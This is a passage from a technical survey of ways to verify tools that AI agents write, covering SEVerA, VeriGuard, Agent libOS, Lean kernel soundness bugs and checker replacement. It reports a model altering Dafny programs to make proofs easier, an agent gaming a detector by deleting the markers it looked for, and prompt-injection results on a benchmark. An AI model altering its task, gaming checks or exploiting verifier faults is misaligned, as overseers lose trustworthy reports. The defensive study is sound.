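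The planner then tried y = a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. For x between 0 and 1, lowering the exponent never makes x^d smaller, so x^d ≥ x^0.8. For x ≥ 1, raising the exponent never makes x^d smaller, so x^d ≥ √x. Multiplying by a preserves both bounds because a is at least 1. The formula therefore meets the specification for every permitted a and d, and training only has to find good values. It settled on a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, close to the true values of about 1.109 and 0.5. If a network outputs a number outside its range, the fallback moves it to the nearest end of the range.

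### SEVerA's results and its fallbacks

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on four kinds of task: adding proof annotations to Dafny programs without changing the programs themselves, handling customer-service requests under company rules, translating word problems into formulas, and finding formulas from data. In the table, violations are outputs that broke the specification.

| Task | Comparison system | SEVerA |
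|---|---|---|
| Dafny annotation, HumanEvalDafny | 86.9% solved, 4.0% violations | 97.0% solved, none |
| Dafny annotation, DafnyBench | 81.6% solved, 8.2% violations | 89.1% solved, none |
| Customer service, retail | 42.2% solved, none | 53.6% solved, none |
| Customer service, airline | 39.4% solved, none | 52.6% solved, none |
| Word problems | 44.7% correct, 2.1% violations | 66.0% correct, none |
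| Formulas from data (5% noise) | Error of 0.158; 31% of formulas broke the bounds | Error of 0.020, no violations |

The Dafny tasks show why the specification matters. On HumanEvalDafny, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without SEVerA produced programs that verified in 76.8 per cent of cases, but it left the original program intact in only 73.7 per cent because it sometimes altered the program to make the proof easier. On the formula task, SEVerA found a verified program in 33 of 35 cases. The errors in the table are averages over cases where the formulas respected the bounds.

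Some of the tests were small. The airline set has 50 tasks, ten of which were for training, so the gain of 13 percentage points comes from about five tasks. It is also hard to tell how much the proofs themselves improved performance. The version of SEVerA without constraints, which solved 84.8 per cent of HumanEvalDafny, did not give the planner the specification. The full version both gave the planner the specification and enforced it, and seeing the specification may help even without enforcement.

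The proof implies that there should be no violations, but an agent can meet that standard without being useful. In the Dafny tasks, the fallback returns the original program without annotations, which satisfies the contract because the program is unchanged but doesn't help the user. An agent that always used the fallback would also have no violations, so success rates are essential for judging the system. The 97.0 per cent success rate on HumanEvalDafny suggests that the fallback rarely decided the outcome there, since most programs presumably need annotations to verify. In the airline tests, nearly half of the requests went unresolved even though every tool call obeyed the rules.

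The same thing could happen with the log module. SEVerA requires the functions its programs call to have no side effects, so the agent would return a list of files and leave the deletion to trusted code. If the contract requires only that the list contain at most 100 old logs, the empty list is a valid fallback, and the disk may slowly fill up. The clause about leftovers rules out the empty list whenever there are old logs, but the fallback must then be a working selection loop, which leaves the user with little need for the model.

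Banerjee and colleagues prove that, if a verified fallback exists, some guarded program scores at least as well as the model alone. The theorem assumes that the score ranks every compliant output above every violation, but a user with a full disk might reasonably prefer a list with one file too many to an empty one.

SEVerA's trusted base includes Dafny and the tool that translates verified programs into Python, as well as the contracts and axioms for library functions. Banerjee and colleagues treat checking the axioms as out of scope, but mistakes are easy to make. One axiom in their formula example is that, for any x up to 1, raising the exponent never makes a power of x larger. This is false for some negative numbers, since (−2)² is 4 while (−2)¹ is −2. The program in the example takes powers only of positive numbers, so its argument still holds, but a false axiom could let the verifier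 accept a faulty result in another program.

### VeriGuard: a verified rule with unverified inputs

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies a rule about the agent's actions, but not the agent's own code. The user states the rule in plain language, for example that the agent must not email anyone outside the company. A model turns this into a Python function that allows or denies an action, and formal constraints the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then runs generated tests, and Nagini, a Python verifier, tries to prove that the function meets its constraints. Errors at any stage go back to the model for another attempt.

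While the agent works, the harness submits each proposed action to the function. The function needs exact arguments, such as a list of recipients, but the action may be described in ordinary text, so a language model extracts them. This extraction can introduce errors. In an example from VeriGuard's prompts, the text gives one recipient's email address and identifies the other only as "Dona Jhonson", but the extracted list contains `dona@example.com`, which appears nowhere in the text. The function could apply its rule correctly to this address while the message goes to a different one.

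VeriGuard stopped every attack in tests on Agent Security Bench, but formal verification may not be the reason. In this benchmark, attackers plant instructions in an agent's prompts, tool results or memory. Without a defence, between 50 and 64 per cent of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model. A simpler guard that asked a model directly whether each action complied also stopped every attack, but agents using VeriGuard completed more of their legitimate tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 63.3 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for the simpler guard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. The proof may still catch errors that these attacks didn't exploit, but the benchmark provides no evidence of it.

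Agents completed 44.6 per cent of their tasks when the harness blocked forbidden tool calls without explanation, and 63.3 per cent when it also told them which rule they had broken and asked for a new plan. When the harness issued warnings without blocking calls, 11.9 per cent of attacks succeeded.

Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a model may translate the user's request into the wrong constraints, so the user has to confirm them. VeriGuard is also a poor fit for the log module because the proposed action, a call such as `delete_old_logs(30)`, doesn't show how many files the module will delete. A verified rule could reject a negative number of days, but it could enforce the 100-file limit only if the harness also intercepted the deletions inside the tool.

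### Agent libOS: limits at run time

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) follows the same principle as L3M, that an agent may change what it can ask for without changing what it is allowed to affect. Eisenach and colleagues call Agent libOS the closest system to their own. The two systems differ mainly in when the checks happen.

Agents in this system write their tools in TypeScript. Before running a tool, the harness rejects any attempt to import other code. The tool can request operations, such as reading a file, only through a single entry point. A request succeeds only if the agent's process is live, holds a capability for that resource, stays within the limits set for the task and has enough budget left. A fixed policy or a human must also approve the request, but approval can't override a missing capability or any other failed condition.

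Agent libOS checks separately where information may go. The runtime attaches labels to data, and combined data keeps the most sensitive label. Before data leaves, the runtime compares its label with the destination's clearance. In some cases a human can release sensitive data to a particular destination, but each release covers only one payload and works only once. L3M has a design for tracking information this way, but its developers haven't implemented it.

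A capability can also have a limited number of uses, which might enforce the limit on log deletions. The host could allow 100 deletions in `LOG_DIR` for each call and refuse the next one. The host would have to count files rather than uses, because if it offered an operation that deletes 64 files at once, a capability with 100 uses would let the module delete 6,400.

Zhang's evidence comes from tests. All 33 scripted tasks, which covered files, shell commands, Git and agent-written tools, succeeded and met their safety criteria. Across 119 checks, the runtime allowed no unauthorised effects and blocked no authorised ones. All runs of 12 longer workflows with a real model were safe and successful. Zhang doesn't claim to have proved that arbitrary TypeScript code stays confined, or that the system isolates tools as strongly as an operating system kernel would.

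These tests can't show how often an attacker would succeed. Even if the 119 checks were a random sample of all possible requests, the failure rate could still be as high as about 2.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But someone chose the checks, and an attacker will look for a case nobody thought to include. Zhang also reports a known exception to the rule that every operation must satisfy all the conditions.

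### How the four systems compare

| System | What it checks | When | Whose specification | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3M | What a tool can reach | At load time, and again on each operation | A human's grant; the agent declares the tool's effects | Lean, the code that carries out operations, Linux, and the human who writes the grant |
| SEVerA | Whether an agent program meets its specification | Before use; guards test model outputs at run time | The user's; the planner writes contracts for model calls | Dafny, the translator to Python, library contracts and axioms |
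| VeriGuard | Whether a rule meets its constraints, and then whether each action obeys the rule | Before use, and before each action | A model's translation of the user's request | Nagini, the model that extracts arguments, and the user's review |
| Agent libOS | Each operation that a tool requests | Almost entirely at run time | Permissions and limits set by the host | The Python runtime, database, operating system, service providers and human approvers |

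L3M and Agent libOS are the easiest to use with many small tools, because one grant covers every tool an agent writes. But they guarantee little about what a tool does within that grant. SEVerA can exclude the faulty log module if the user includes the limit of 100 in the specification and describes the library functions correctly. This work makes sense for a program that will run thousands of times, but probably not for a tool an agent will use twice.

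Of the four, only VeriGuard has a main guarantee that depends on a language model interpreting the situation correctly at run time. In SEVerA, a model can produce bad output, but ordinary code tests the output before using it. L3M and Agent libOS enforce their limits on the assumption that the model may be following an attacker's instructions.

A harness could combine these approaches. L3M already uses a language in which an agent could prove that its log module never deletes more than 100 files, but L3M's type for tools has no place to state such a requirement. If it did, L3M could keep its automatic check for ordinary tools and require a proof for the few where a mistake would be serious, though someone would still have to write the requirement.

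## Trusting the checker, and replacing it

L3M relies on Lean to keep bad tools out, and SEVerA relies on Dafny. If the checker has a fault, a module can break its specification and still pass. An agent that keeps whatever passes may find such a fault, much as Tan's models found gaps in their specifications. There may also be good reasons to replace the checker, for example with a faster one, and the harness then needs evidence that the replacement can be trusted.

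### What a small kernel takes out of the trusted base

In Lean, a theorem is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. One theorem about the log module is that n < 100 implies n + 1 ≤ 100. A tactic may search for the proof by any method, including guesswork, but it must produce a complete expression, called a proof term. The kernel then checks that term against the theorem. A faulty tactic, or a language model that writes nonsense, can at worst produce a term that the kernel rejects.

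Slides from Lean (2026) describe `grind`, a tactic inspired by SMT solvers that produces ordinary proof terms for the kernel. It mishandled certain binary numbers, and Lean's release notes of 10 August (2026) mention a case in which the resulting proof failed in the kernel. The user lost a proof, but Lean did not accept a false theorem.

Dafny and Verus normally have no such second step. To establish the same condition, the solver searches for a number n with n < 100 and n + 1 > 100. If it reports that none exists, the tool accepts the condition without a small program checking the solver's reasoning. The trusted base therefore includes the solver, which may have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and the software that translates programs into formulas for it. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a widely used solver,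 that could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs. Some solvers can write out their reasoning for a separate program to check, and BCF uses this to let the Linux kernel use a solver without trusting it.

A kernel still relies on other software. Lean's developers rewrote almost all of Lean 4 in Lean (Broekhoff, 2025), but the kernel remains in C++. It needs a compiler, a runtime that manages memory, and a library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Older versions of that library could make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases, so Lean requires a newer version (Lean release notes, 21 August 2026).

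### The faults of 2026

The worst fault a kernel can have is a soundness bug, which lets it accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true. Any statement follows from False, so anyone with such a proof could also prove that 128 is at most 100, and the batching log module would pass. Theorem provers have always had soundness bugs, but in 2026 AI models began to find them quickly.

On 22 July, Lean fixed a bug that could get a bad proof accepted. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for that day (2026). To exploit it, an attacker's code had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to do the same.

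The next fault was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparently complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it was invalid. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained in a postmortem that the kernel had omitted a check on part of certain type definitions. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes him at length. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report and released a corrected version of Lean (2026) the same day. De Moura calls the fault a bug in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory.

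The developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. The release of 10 August lists five definite soundness faults, including the two from July, and several extra checks. Eleven days later, they fixed three more faults, two in the kernel and one in the runtime. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three using the company's internal models. According to Lean's release notes of 14 September (2026), these three need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for people who check proofs from untrusted sources but not for those who only check their own work. A harness that loads modules from an agent is checking proofs from an untrusted source.

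People found seven similar faults in Rocq's kernel with AI help. The entry *CVE-2026-72714* in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a Rocq fault that also allows a proof of False. No fix was available when the entry appeared in August.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits reported a case that looked just as bad but was not a kernel fault. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that a Lean function has both a definition in the logic and machine code produced by the compiler. For one low-level text function, the two gave different answers on an extreme input. This leads to a contradiction only if a proof is allowed to run compiled code and treat the answer as established, which Lean offers as a faster option. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining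 disagreement within five days.

For an agent's module, such a disagreement matters even if the proof never uses the shortcut, because the proof is about the definition while the harness runs the machine code. This one needed an extremely large text position, so an ordinary log module would not have run into it.

### How far the defences held

How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones meant to mislead. Lean's guidance recommends its strictest procedure for malicious attempts and lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that call for it, along with proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards.

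The easiest defence is to list the axioms that a proof depends on. This exposed the Trail of Bits case immediately, because a proof that relies on the compiler depends on an axiom beyond Lean's standard three. L3M rejects any additional axiom, so it would have rejected this proof. But the list doesn't reveal a fault in the kernel, since a proof of False that the kernel wrongly accepts may use no axioms. The Rocq fault in the OSV entry has this effect, and Rocq's own command for listing assumptions reports nothing wrong.

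The stricter procedure uses a tool described in Lean's *Comparator*. It works like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, without the proof.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, so that any code in the file runs where it can do little harm.
3. It exports the proof term and the definitions to a plain data file.
4. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the file is well formed and that the theorem in it matches the trusted statement.
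5. It replays the proof in a fresh copy of Lean's kernel, in a separately written kernel, or in both.

The submitted code never runs in the process that makes the decision, so the fault of 22 July did not affect Comparator. The comparison in step 4 detects when an author has proved an easier theorem or changed a definition. Neither measure stopped the fault of 28 July. The false proof had the right statement, it survived export as plain data, and Lean's kernel accepted it when Comparator replayed it. Of the five soundness faults in the release of 10 August, two could get past Comparator if it used only Lean's kernel.

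That leaves separately written kernels. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another, lean4lean, is written in Lean so that people can prove properties of the checker itself.

| Fault in official Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on type definitions (fixed 28 July) | Did not have this fault, but a week-old version accepted the same proof because of another | Affected |
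| Test for whether two expressions are equal (August) | Caught both false proofs | Not reported |
| Test for whether an expression is a proposition (August) | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
| Memory fault in the runtime (August) | Unaffected | Probably affected, since it uses the same runtime |

In the July result, Kumar's proof got past both Lean's kernel and nanoda. Nanoda performed the check that Lean's kernel omitted, but it had an unrelated fault, which its developers had fixed a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. De Moura concludes that a second kernel is still worth having, because the proof relied on a different fault in each, but that users need current versions of both.

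The table suggests that faults in different kernels are related. If two kernels each wrongly accept one malicious proof in a thousand, both may therefore accept more than the one in a million expected from unrelated faults. Lean4lean's treatment of type definitions is ported from the official kernel, so it inherited the missing check, and nanoda shared one of the August faults. An attacker can also look for a proof that both kernels accept. A second kernel makes the attack harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

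In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two practitioners who know Lean well bet 256 dollars on whether, within a year, an AI-written proof of some significant result will pass Comparator and fool experienced Lean programmers for at least 48 hours. One bets that it will, arguing that training by trial and error tends to produce models that cheat and that Lean is an obvious place to train them. The other also expects more faults but thinks people will spot the cheating. A false proof has to reach the kernel as an inert data file, which experts can inspect in many ways without running the attacker's code, and tricks that fool one tool often look broken in another. July's faulty type definition, for instance, would have produced an error if written as ordinary source code.

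That argument depends on experts taking an interest. They would look at a disproof of the Collatz conjecture immediately, but they are unlikely to spend two days checking the proof that came with a log-deletion tool.

### The Gödel machine

So far people have repaired the checkers. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 that a machine could improve all of its own software, including the part that judges improvements, if it first proved that each change was an improvement. He called this design a Gödel machine.

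It starts with two programs that run side by side. One acts in the world, and the other searches for proofs. The searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, what the machine knows about its environment, the machine's complete initial software, and a utility function, usually the total reward it can expect in the rest of its life. It works as follows:

1. The searcher proposes a program that would rewrite some or all of the software.
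2. It looks for a proof that making this rewrite now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the software alone and continuing to search.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite. Otherwise nothing changes.

In the second step's comparison, leaving the software alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof must also show that waiting is not worthwhile. Suppose a new log module would save two seconds on each of 1,000 remaining calls but take an hour to install. The rewrite would take 3,600 seconds and save only 2,000, so if utility depends only on time, no valid proof exists and the machine keeps the old module.

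Schmidhuber shows that every rewrite is optimal in this sense, given the axioms and the utility function. This guarantee depends mostly on the axioms, which for a machine on a real network would have to describe users, other programs and the odds of hardware failure. If the axioms are wrong, the machine can make a harmful change based on a valid proof. Many good changes have no proof, or none that a search would find in reasonable time. Nobody has built a Gödel machine that does useful work at any scale.

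The design also has a problem in principle when the rewrite changes the proof searcher itself, because the machine must then establish that it will do well by acting on proofs it has not yet seen.

### Löb's theorem and the successor

Let T be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Arithmetic can express □P, because a proof is a finite text and a number can encode it. Anyone who trusts T believes that □P → P for every statement P. Martin Löb showed in 1955 how little of this T can prove about itself:

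If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. The argument needs three standard facts about provability. If T proves P, it also proves □P. T proves that □(P → Q) and □P together imply □Q. T also proves □P → □□P. Now suppose T proves □P → P. Gödel's method for building self-referential statements gives a statement L that T can prove equivalent to □L → P, roughly "if this statement is provable, then P".

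1. T proves L → (□L → P), which is half of the equivalence.
2. By the first two facts, T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
3. By the third fact, □L already gives □□L, so T proves □L → □P.
4. By assumption, T proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P.
5. This is the statement equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. T therefore proves □L and, by step 4, P.

If P is a false statement such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T never proves 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

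Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the result to self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose a harness loads a module m only if it has a proof in T that m is safe. The agent now proposes a new harness, which will also load any module that T proves safe, and the old harness demands a proof that the new one is safe:

1. The old harness needs a proof in T that every module the new harness loads is safe.
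2. T can describe how the new harness works, so it can prove that if the new harness loads m, then □(m is safe).
3. It still has to get from □(m is safe) to "m is safe", for every m.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that step for a particular m only if it proves that m is safe.
5. But "every m" includes a module that deletes the user's thesis. T would have to prove this module safe as well.

If T is sound, it therefore can't provide the general guarantee. The old harness has to reject the new one even though both use the same standard and the new one may be good.

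The difficulty lies in approving proofs in advance. If the new harness supplies a proof that a particular module is safe, the old one can check it in the usual way. Real checkers also have a size limit, and for any fixed limit, T could in principle confirm the claim by going through every possible module and proof. But even a limit of a few hundred characters leaves far too many cases for this to be practical.

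### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest approach is never to replace the checker. The agent may rewrite its tools, its prompts and even its method of finding proofs, but a fixed checker that it can't alter examines every proof. As in proof-carrying code, the host doesn't need to trust the author, so a new author makes no difference. The drawback is that the agent can't improve the checker, and someone else must fix the checker's faults.

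Another way is to use a stronger theory to justify trust in a weaker one. Let T₁ be T with an added axiom that everything T proves is true. A harness that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, since the missing step is now an axiom. It can't approve a successor that uses T₁, because Löb's theorem applies to T₁ too. Repeating this up to T₁₀ lets the agent replace its checker ten times, each time with one that uses a weaker theory, before it has to stop. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways to avoid this decline and considered their solutions incomplete.

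The method works well for a single step, and people have used it on real provers. In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light, a prover with a very small kernel, to prove that a version of its logic without the axiom of infinity is consistent. He also proved the full logic consistent after adding a stronger axiom. Kumar, who published the Collatz file, is also a co-author of Candle, a version of HOL Light whose correctness proof covers the program as well as the logic. These proofs rest on assumptions at least as strong as the ones they justify, but they can still expose programming mistakes, and every Lean kernel fault in 2026 was a programming mistake.

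The third way is to ask for less. The old checker does not need to know that everything the new one accepts is true. It can settle for a proof of this:

if the new checker accepts a proof of P, then the old checker has a proof of P.

This statement compares two programs that handle texts and makes no claim about truth, so Löb's theorem does not prevent a proof of it. Jared Davis built a prover called Milawa on this principle in his doctoral work, finished in 2009. Its kernel has about 1,700 lines of Lisp and accepts only very small steps, which makes proofs long. A user can submit a new checker that takes bigger steps, together with a proof of the statement above. If the kernel accepts the proof, Milawa uses the new checker from then on.

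The original kernel might need a dozen small steps about addition and order to get from n < 100 to n + 1 ≤ 100. A new checker could accept this as one step, provided its author has proved that such a step always expands into small steps that the kernel would accept. Milawa never has to carry out the expansion, because the proof shows that one exists. Davis built a series of checkers this way, each approved by the one before, and the last could handle the kind of large steps that people use in practice.

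Unlike the chain of weaker theories, this one can go on forever. If the third checker accepts only what the second could prove, and the second only what the first could prove, then the third accepts only what the first could prove. An agent could keep replacing its checker with no loss of strength, but no later checker could prove a theorem that the original couldn't. This limit hardly matters for most load-time checks, because the aim of replacing the checker is to make proofs shorter and checking faster, and the log module needs no exotic mathematics.

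Replacing the checker safely depends on the original kernel being sound. If the kernel accepts a proof of False, it will also accept a "proof" that a corrupt checker is faithful to it, and after the switch the corrupt checker will decide which proofs to accept. A harness that used Lean's kernel this way before 28 July could have accepted a corrupt checker and kept using it after the fault was fixed. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used another prover, HOL4, to verify Milawa's kernel and the Lisp system under it down to the machine code. Few other checkers have been verified this way, and even this verification relies on HOL4 and the hardware.

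### Benchmarks in place of proofs

Most self-modifying agents avoid the problem by not requiring proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues published in 2025, takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but drops the central requirement of a proof that each change helps, on the grounds that such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. It keeps an archive of coding agents. A language model edits the code of one agent, and the new version attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it still works. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, the score rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

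A Gödel machine would never have got started on that task, so giving up proof helped a great deal. But it also removed any guarantee about a particular change, since a benchmark, like any test suite, covers only the cases that someone chose. A version can also game the measurement. In one experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues wanted agents to stop falsely claiming to have run tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector looked for.

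*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of evolution with a fixed verifier. The agent writes Lean proofs and is allowed to rewrite its own prompts, tools and working method, and the procedure that proposes the rewrites. It is not allowed to change the runtime, which runs Lean, keeps the scores and manages the tasks.

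A rewritten agent must first pass a basic test that its code runs, which admits it to the evaluation but earns no credit. For each task, the runtime ignores the agent's own report of success, combines the returned proof with the original statement, and checks the result in a trusted copy of Lean. It rejects unfinished proofs and commands that could swap the theorem for another. The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of its files. If the runtime finds that one of its own files has changed, it reverts or rejects the change and records it.

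The tasks change as the agents improve. The best agent of each generation substitutes new problems for those that every agent has solved, and moves to a harder level only when it can solve at least 70 per cent of the current one. To keep scores comparable, the runtime tests that agent again on the new set. If it solved 40 per cent of the old tasks and solves 32 per cent of the new ones, the runtime multiplies later scores by 1.25. Li and colleagues contrast this with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve together with the agents. In their own system, the tasks get harder but the rule for what counts as a correct answer stays the same.

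After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1 per cent of 244 held-out competition problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for the first version and 32.0 per cent for the best agent from a run with fixed tasks. This is well short of the state of the art. Li and colleagues cite Goedel-Architect, a system with a human-designed workflow, which reaches 99.2 per cent on the same test.

A selected agent from the second generation solved 38.9 per cent of the held-out problems, but one from the ninth solved only 11.9 per cent, slightly fewer than the first version. The ninth-generation agent had done well on the tasks of its own generation but had become worse at proving theorems in general. Nothing in the design prevents this, because the only evidence that a rewrite helps is a benchmark score. The fixed verifier ensures only that every proof credited to an agent, whatever its generation, has passed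 the same check.

The check is only as reliable as the copy of Lean that performs it. A copy frozen before 28 July would still contain the July fault, and the agent rightly has no permission to update it. Someone outside the system has to install the fix, and until then the agent could find the fault while searching for anything that scores.

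## Signatures and build records

Before a harness loads a file, it can compare the file's hash with a list of approved hashes to confirm that a checker accepted the file. This works only if the agent can't edit the list. If the checker runs elsewhere or belongs to someone else, an attacker could also alter the list on its way to the harness, but the harness can detect the change if the checker has digitally signed the list.

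### Signing the log module

Suppose the checker has accepted the repaired log module, which deletes files in batches but never more than 100. The signer signs the file's hash and stores the signature next to the module. Before loading the module, the harness hashes the file it finds and checks the signature against that hash, using the signer's public key, which an operator installed in advance. If the signature doesn't match, the harness keeps using the old version.

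If a signature passes verification, someone with access to the private key signed exactly the bytes being checked. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) measured verification at about 33 microseconds per signature on an Apple M2 computer.

A valid signature on a module doesn't prove that the signer read or understood the module, or that the module meets its specification. Someone who steals a copy of the key can make signatures that look the same as the owner's.

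An old signature also remains valid. Suppose an operator signed the version that deletes 128 files because nobody had yet noticed the fault. The faulty module still matches its signature after the repair, so anyone who can put both back in the tools folder can restore it. The signer should therefore sign a short statement instead of the bare hash. The statement would contain the module's name, version number and hash, the hash of the specification it passed, and an expiry date. The harness could then refuse anything out of date.

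### Who should hold the key

If the agent signs the modules it writes, a signature proves only that something with access to the agent's key produced the file. If an attacker uses a malicious web page to make the agent write a bad module, that module will also have a valid signature.

Proof of authorship can help investigators after an accident only if each agent has its own key. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared access keys. The paper adds that anyone can copy an agent and run many instances at once, so even a separate key may not identify one instance unless it is tied to hardware. It also warns that a credential showing what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do.

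A signature is more useful if the checker, rather than the agent, holds the signing key. The agent submits a module, and the checker signs a statement only if the module passes. The signature then shows that this checker accepted this file against the named specification. For this to work, the agent must not be able to choose the specification or run code where the checker keeps its key.

For modules where a mistake would be serious, the harness can also require a person's signature. The signature adds information only if the person examines the module. Someone who approves fifty modules a day from the agent's summaries probably adds very little.

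*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's keys in hardware so that nobody can copy them. An attacker who controls the agent can still make it use the keys. The proposal therefore adds mandates, signed by a person, that limit what the agent may do, and it lets a person approve individual actions.

Signing does little against a malicious author, who can sign malicious work. Bhardwaj notes that OpenClaw, a large open-source agent framework, lets people publish skills without a signature or a review. In early 2026, the company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on OpenClaw's marketplace, 335 of them from one campaign. Mandatory signatures might have made the campaign easier to trace, but the attackers could have created a new key for every skill.

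### Provenance attestations

Some modules are built before they run. For example, an agent might write the log module in Rust and have a build service compile it to WebAssembly. The checker has then examined the Rust source, but the harness loads the WebAssembly file. A provenance attestation connects the two files. It is a signed statement of which source, build process and identity produced a file.

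The open framework in-toto provides a common format for such statements. Each one has a subject, which gives a file's name and hash, and a predicate, which contains the claims about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that defines a predicate for builds. For the log module, the main contents would be roughly these:

```
subject:      delete_old_logs.wasm, with its SHA-256 hash
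builder:      the organisation's build service
source:       the agent-tools repository, at a particular commit
parameters:   release build
signature:    made by the build service
```

The harness verifies the signature and checks that the hash in the attestation matches the file. It should also check that the attestation lists the expected builder and source, since an attacker can easily obtain a valid attestation for a file built somewhere else.

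In-toto can also link several steps. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps, who may perform each one, and which outputs must match which inputs. A layout for the log module could require the checker to sign the hash of the source it accepted and the build service to sign the hash of the source it compiled. If the two hashes differ, the harness rejects the module.

SLSA grades builds by how hard it is to falsify their provenance. At Build Level 1, provenance exists but may be easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep its signing credentials out of reach of the build steps. According to SLSA's maintainers, moving from Level 2 to Level 3 means that a user trusts the build platform instead of every developer who can influence the build.

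Level 3 is particularly relevant to code that an agent writes, because a build often includes tests that execute that code. Without isolation, the code may be able to access the credentials used to sign statements about it.

### Short-lived keys and public logs

A key that stays valid for years gives thieves plenty of time to steal it. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, uses temporary keys instead:

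1. The build service gives a running job a short-lived token that identifies its repository and workflow.
2. A program in the job creates a new pair of keys, and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. The authority issues a certificate that links the key to the job's identity. It expires after about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the file's hash, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key.

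A harness can verify the signature years later, because the log shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

The log arranges its entries in a hash tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until one hash remains. A log of a billion entries can prove that it contains a particular one by supplying only about 30 hashes, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. Changing an old entry would change the final hash, so anyone who had kept an earlier copy of that hash could detect the change. A project's owners can also watch the log for signatures they didn't expect, although this reveals misuse only after it has happened.

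The build still needs protection when keys are temporary, because anyone who obtains the token while the job is running can sign as that job.

### Reproducible builds and Thompson's compiler

Provenance records what the build service observed. A reproducible build lets other people check the result by compiling the same source with the same tools and comparing hashes. Developers first have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the time of compilation or the order in which the operating system lists files. If several independent builders obtain identical bytes, an attacker who tampered with the output would have had to compromise all of them or something they share.

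They may all share a compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why this matters in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler's source so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would find the change. So the attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes into its output whenever it compiles its own source. The attacker compiles this version once, installs the result and restores the clean source.

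From then on, the installed compiler turns clean compiler source into another compromised compiler, which turns clean login source into a compromised login program. Reading the source doesn't reveal the compromise, and neither does comparing hashes, because every builder who uses this compiler gets the same bytes. A compiler could similarly drop the limit of 100 whenever it recognised the log module. The proof about the source would still be valid, but the harness would load a program that deletes more than the limit allows.

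David A. Wheeler's reply, which he published in 2005 and developed in his doctoral thesis of 2009, is called diverse double-compiling. Let A be the suspect compiler, S its source, and T an independently written compiler. Suppose that A, given S, produces an exact copy of itself. The test goes as follows:

1. Compile S with T, and call the result A₁. Its bytes differ from A's because T generates different machine code, but it should behave as S specifies.
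2. Compile S with A₁, and call the result A₂.
3. Compare A₂ with A, byte for byte.

If A is clean, it behaves the same way as A₁, so both produce the same output from S, and A₂ is identical to A. If A contains a hidden change, A₂ lacks it and the files differ. T can be slow or faulty as long as it compiles S correctly. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted.

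A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source. Someone still has to read the source, because an attacker may have put a fault there.

### The TanStack compromise

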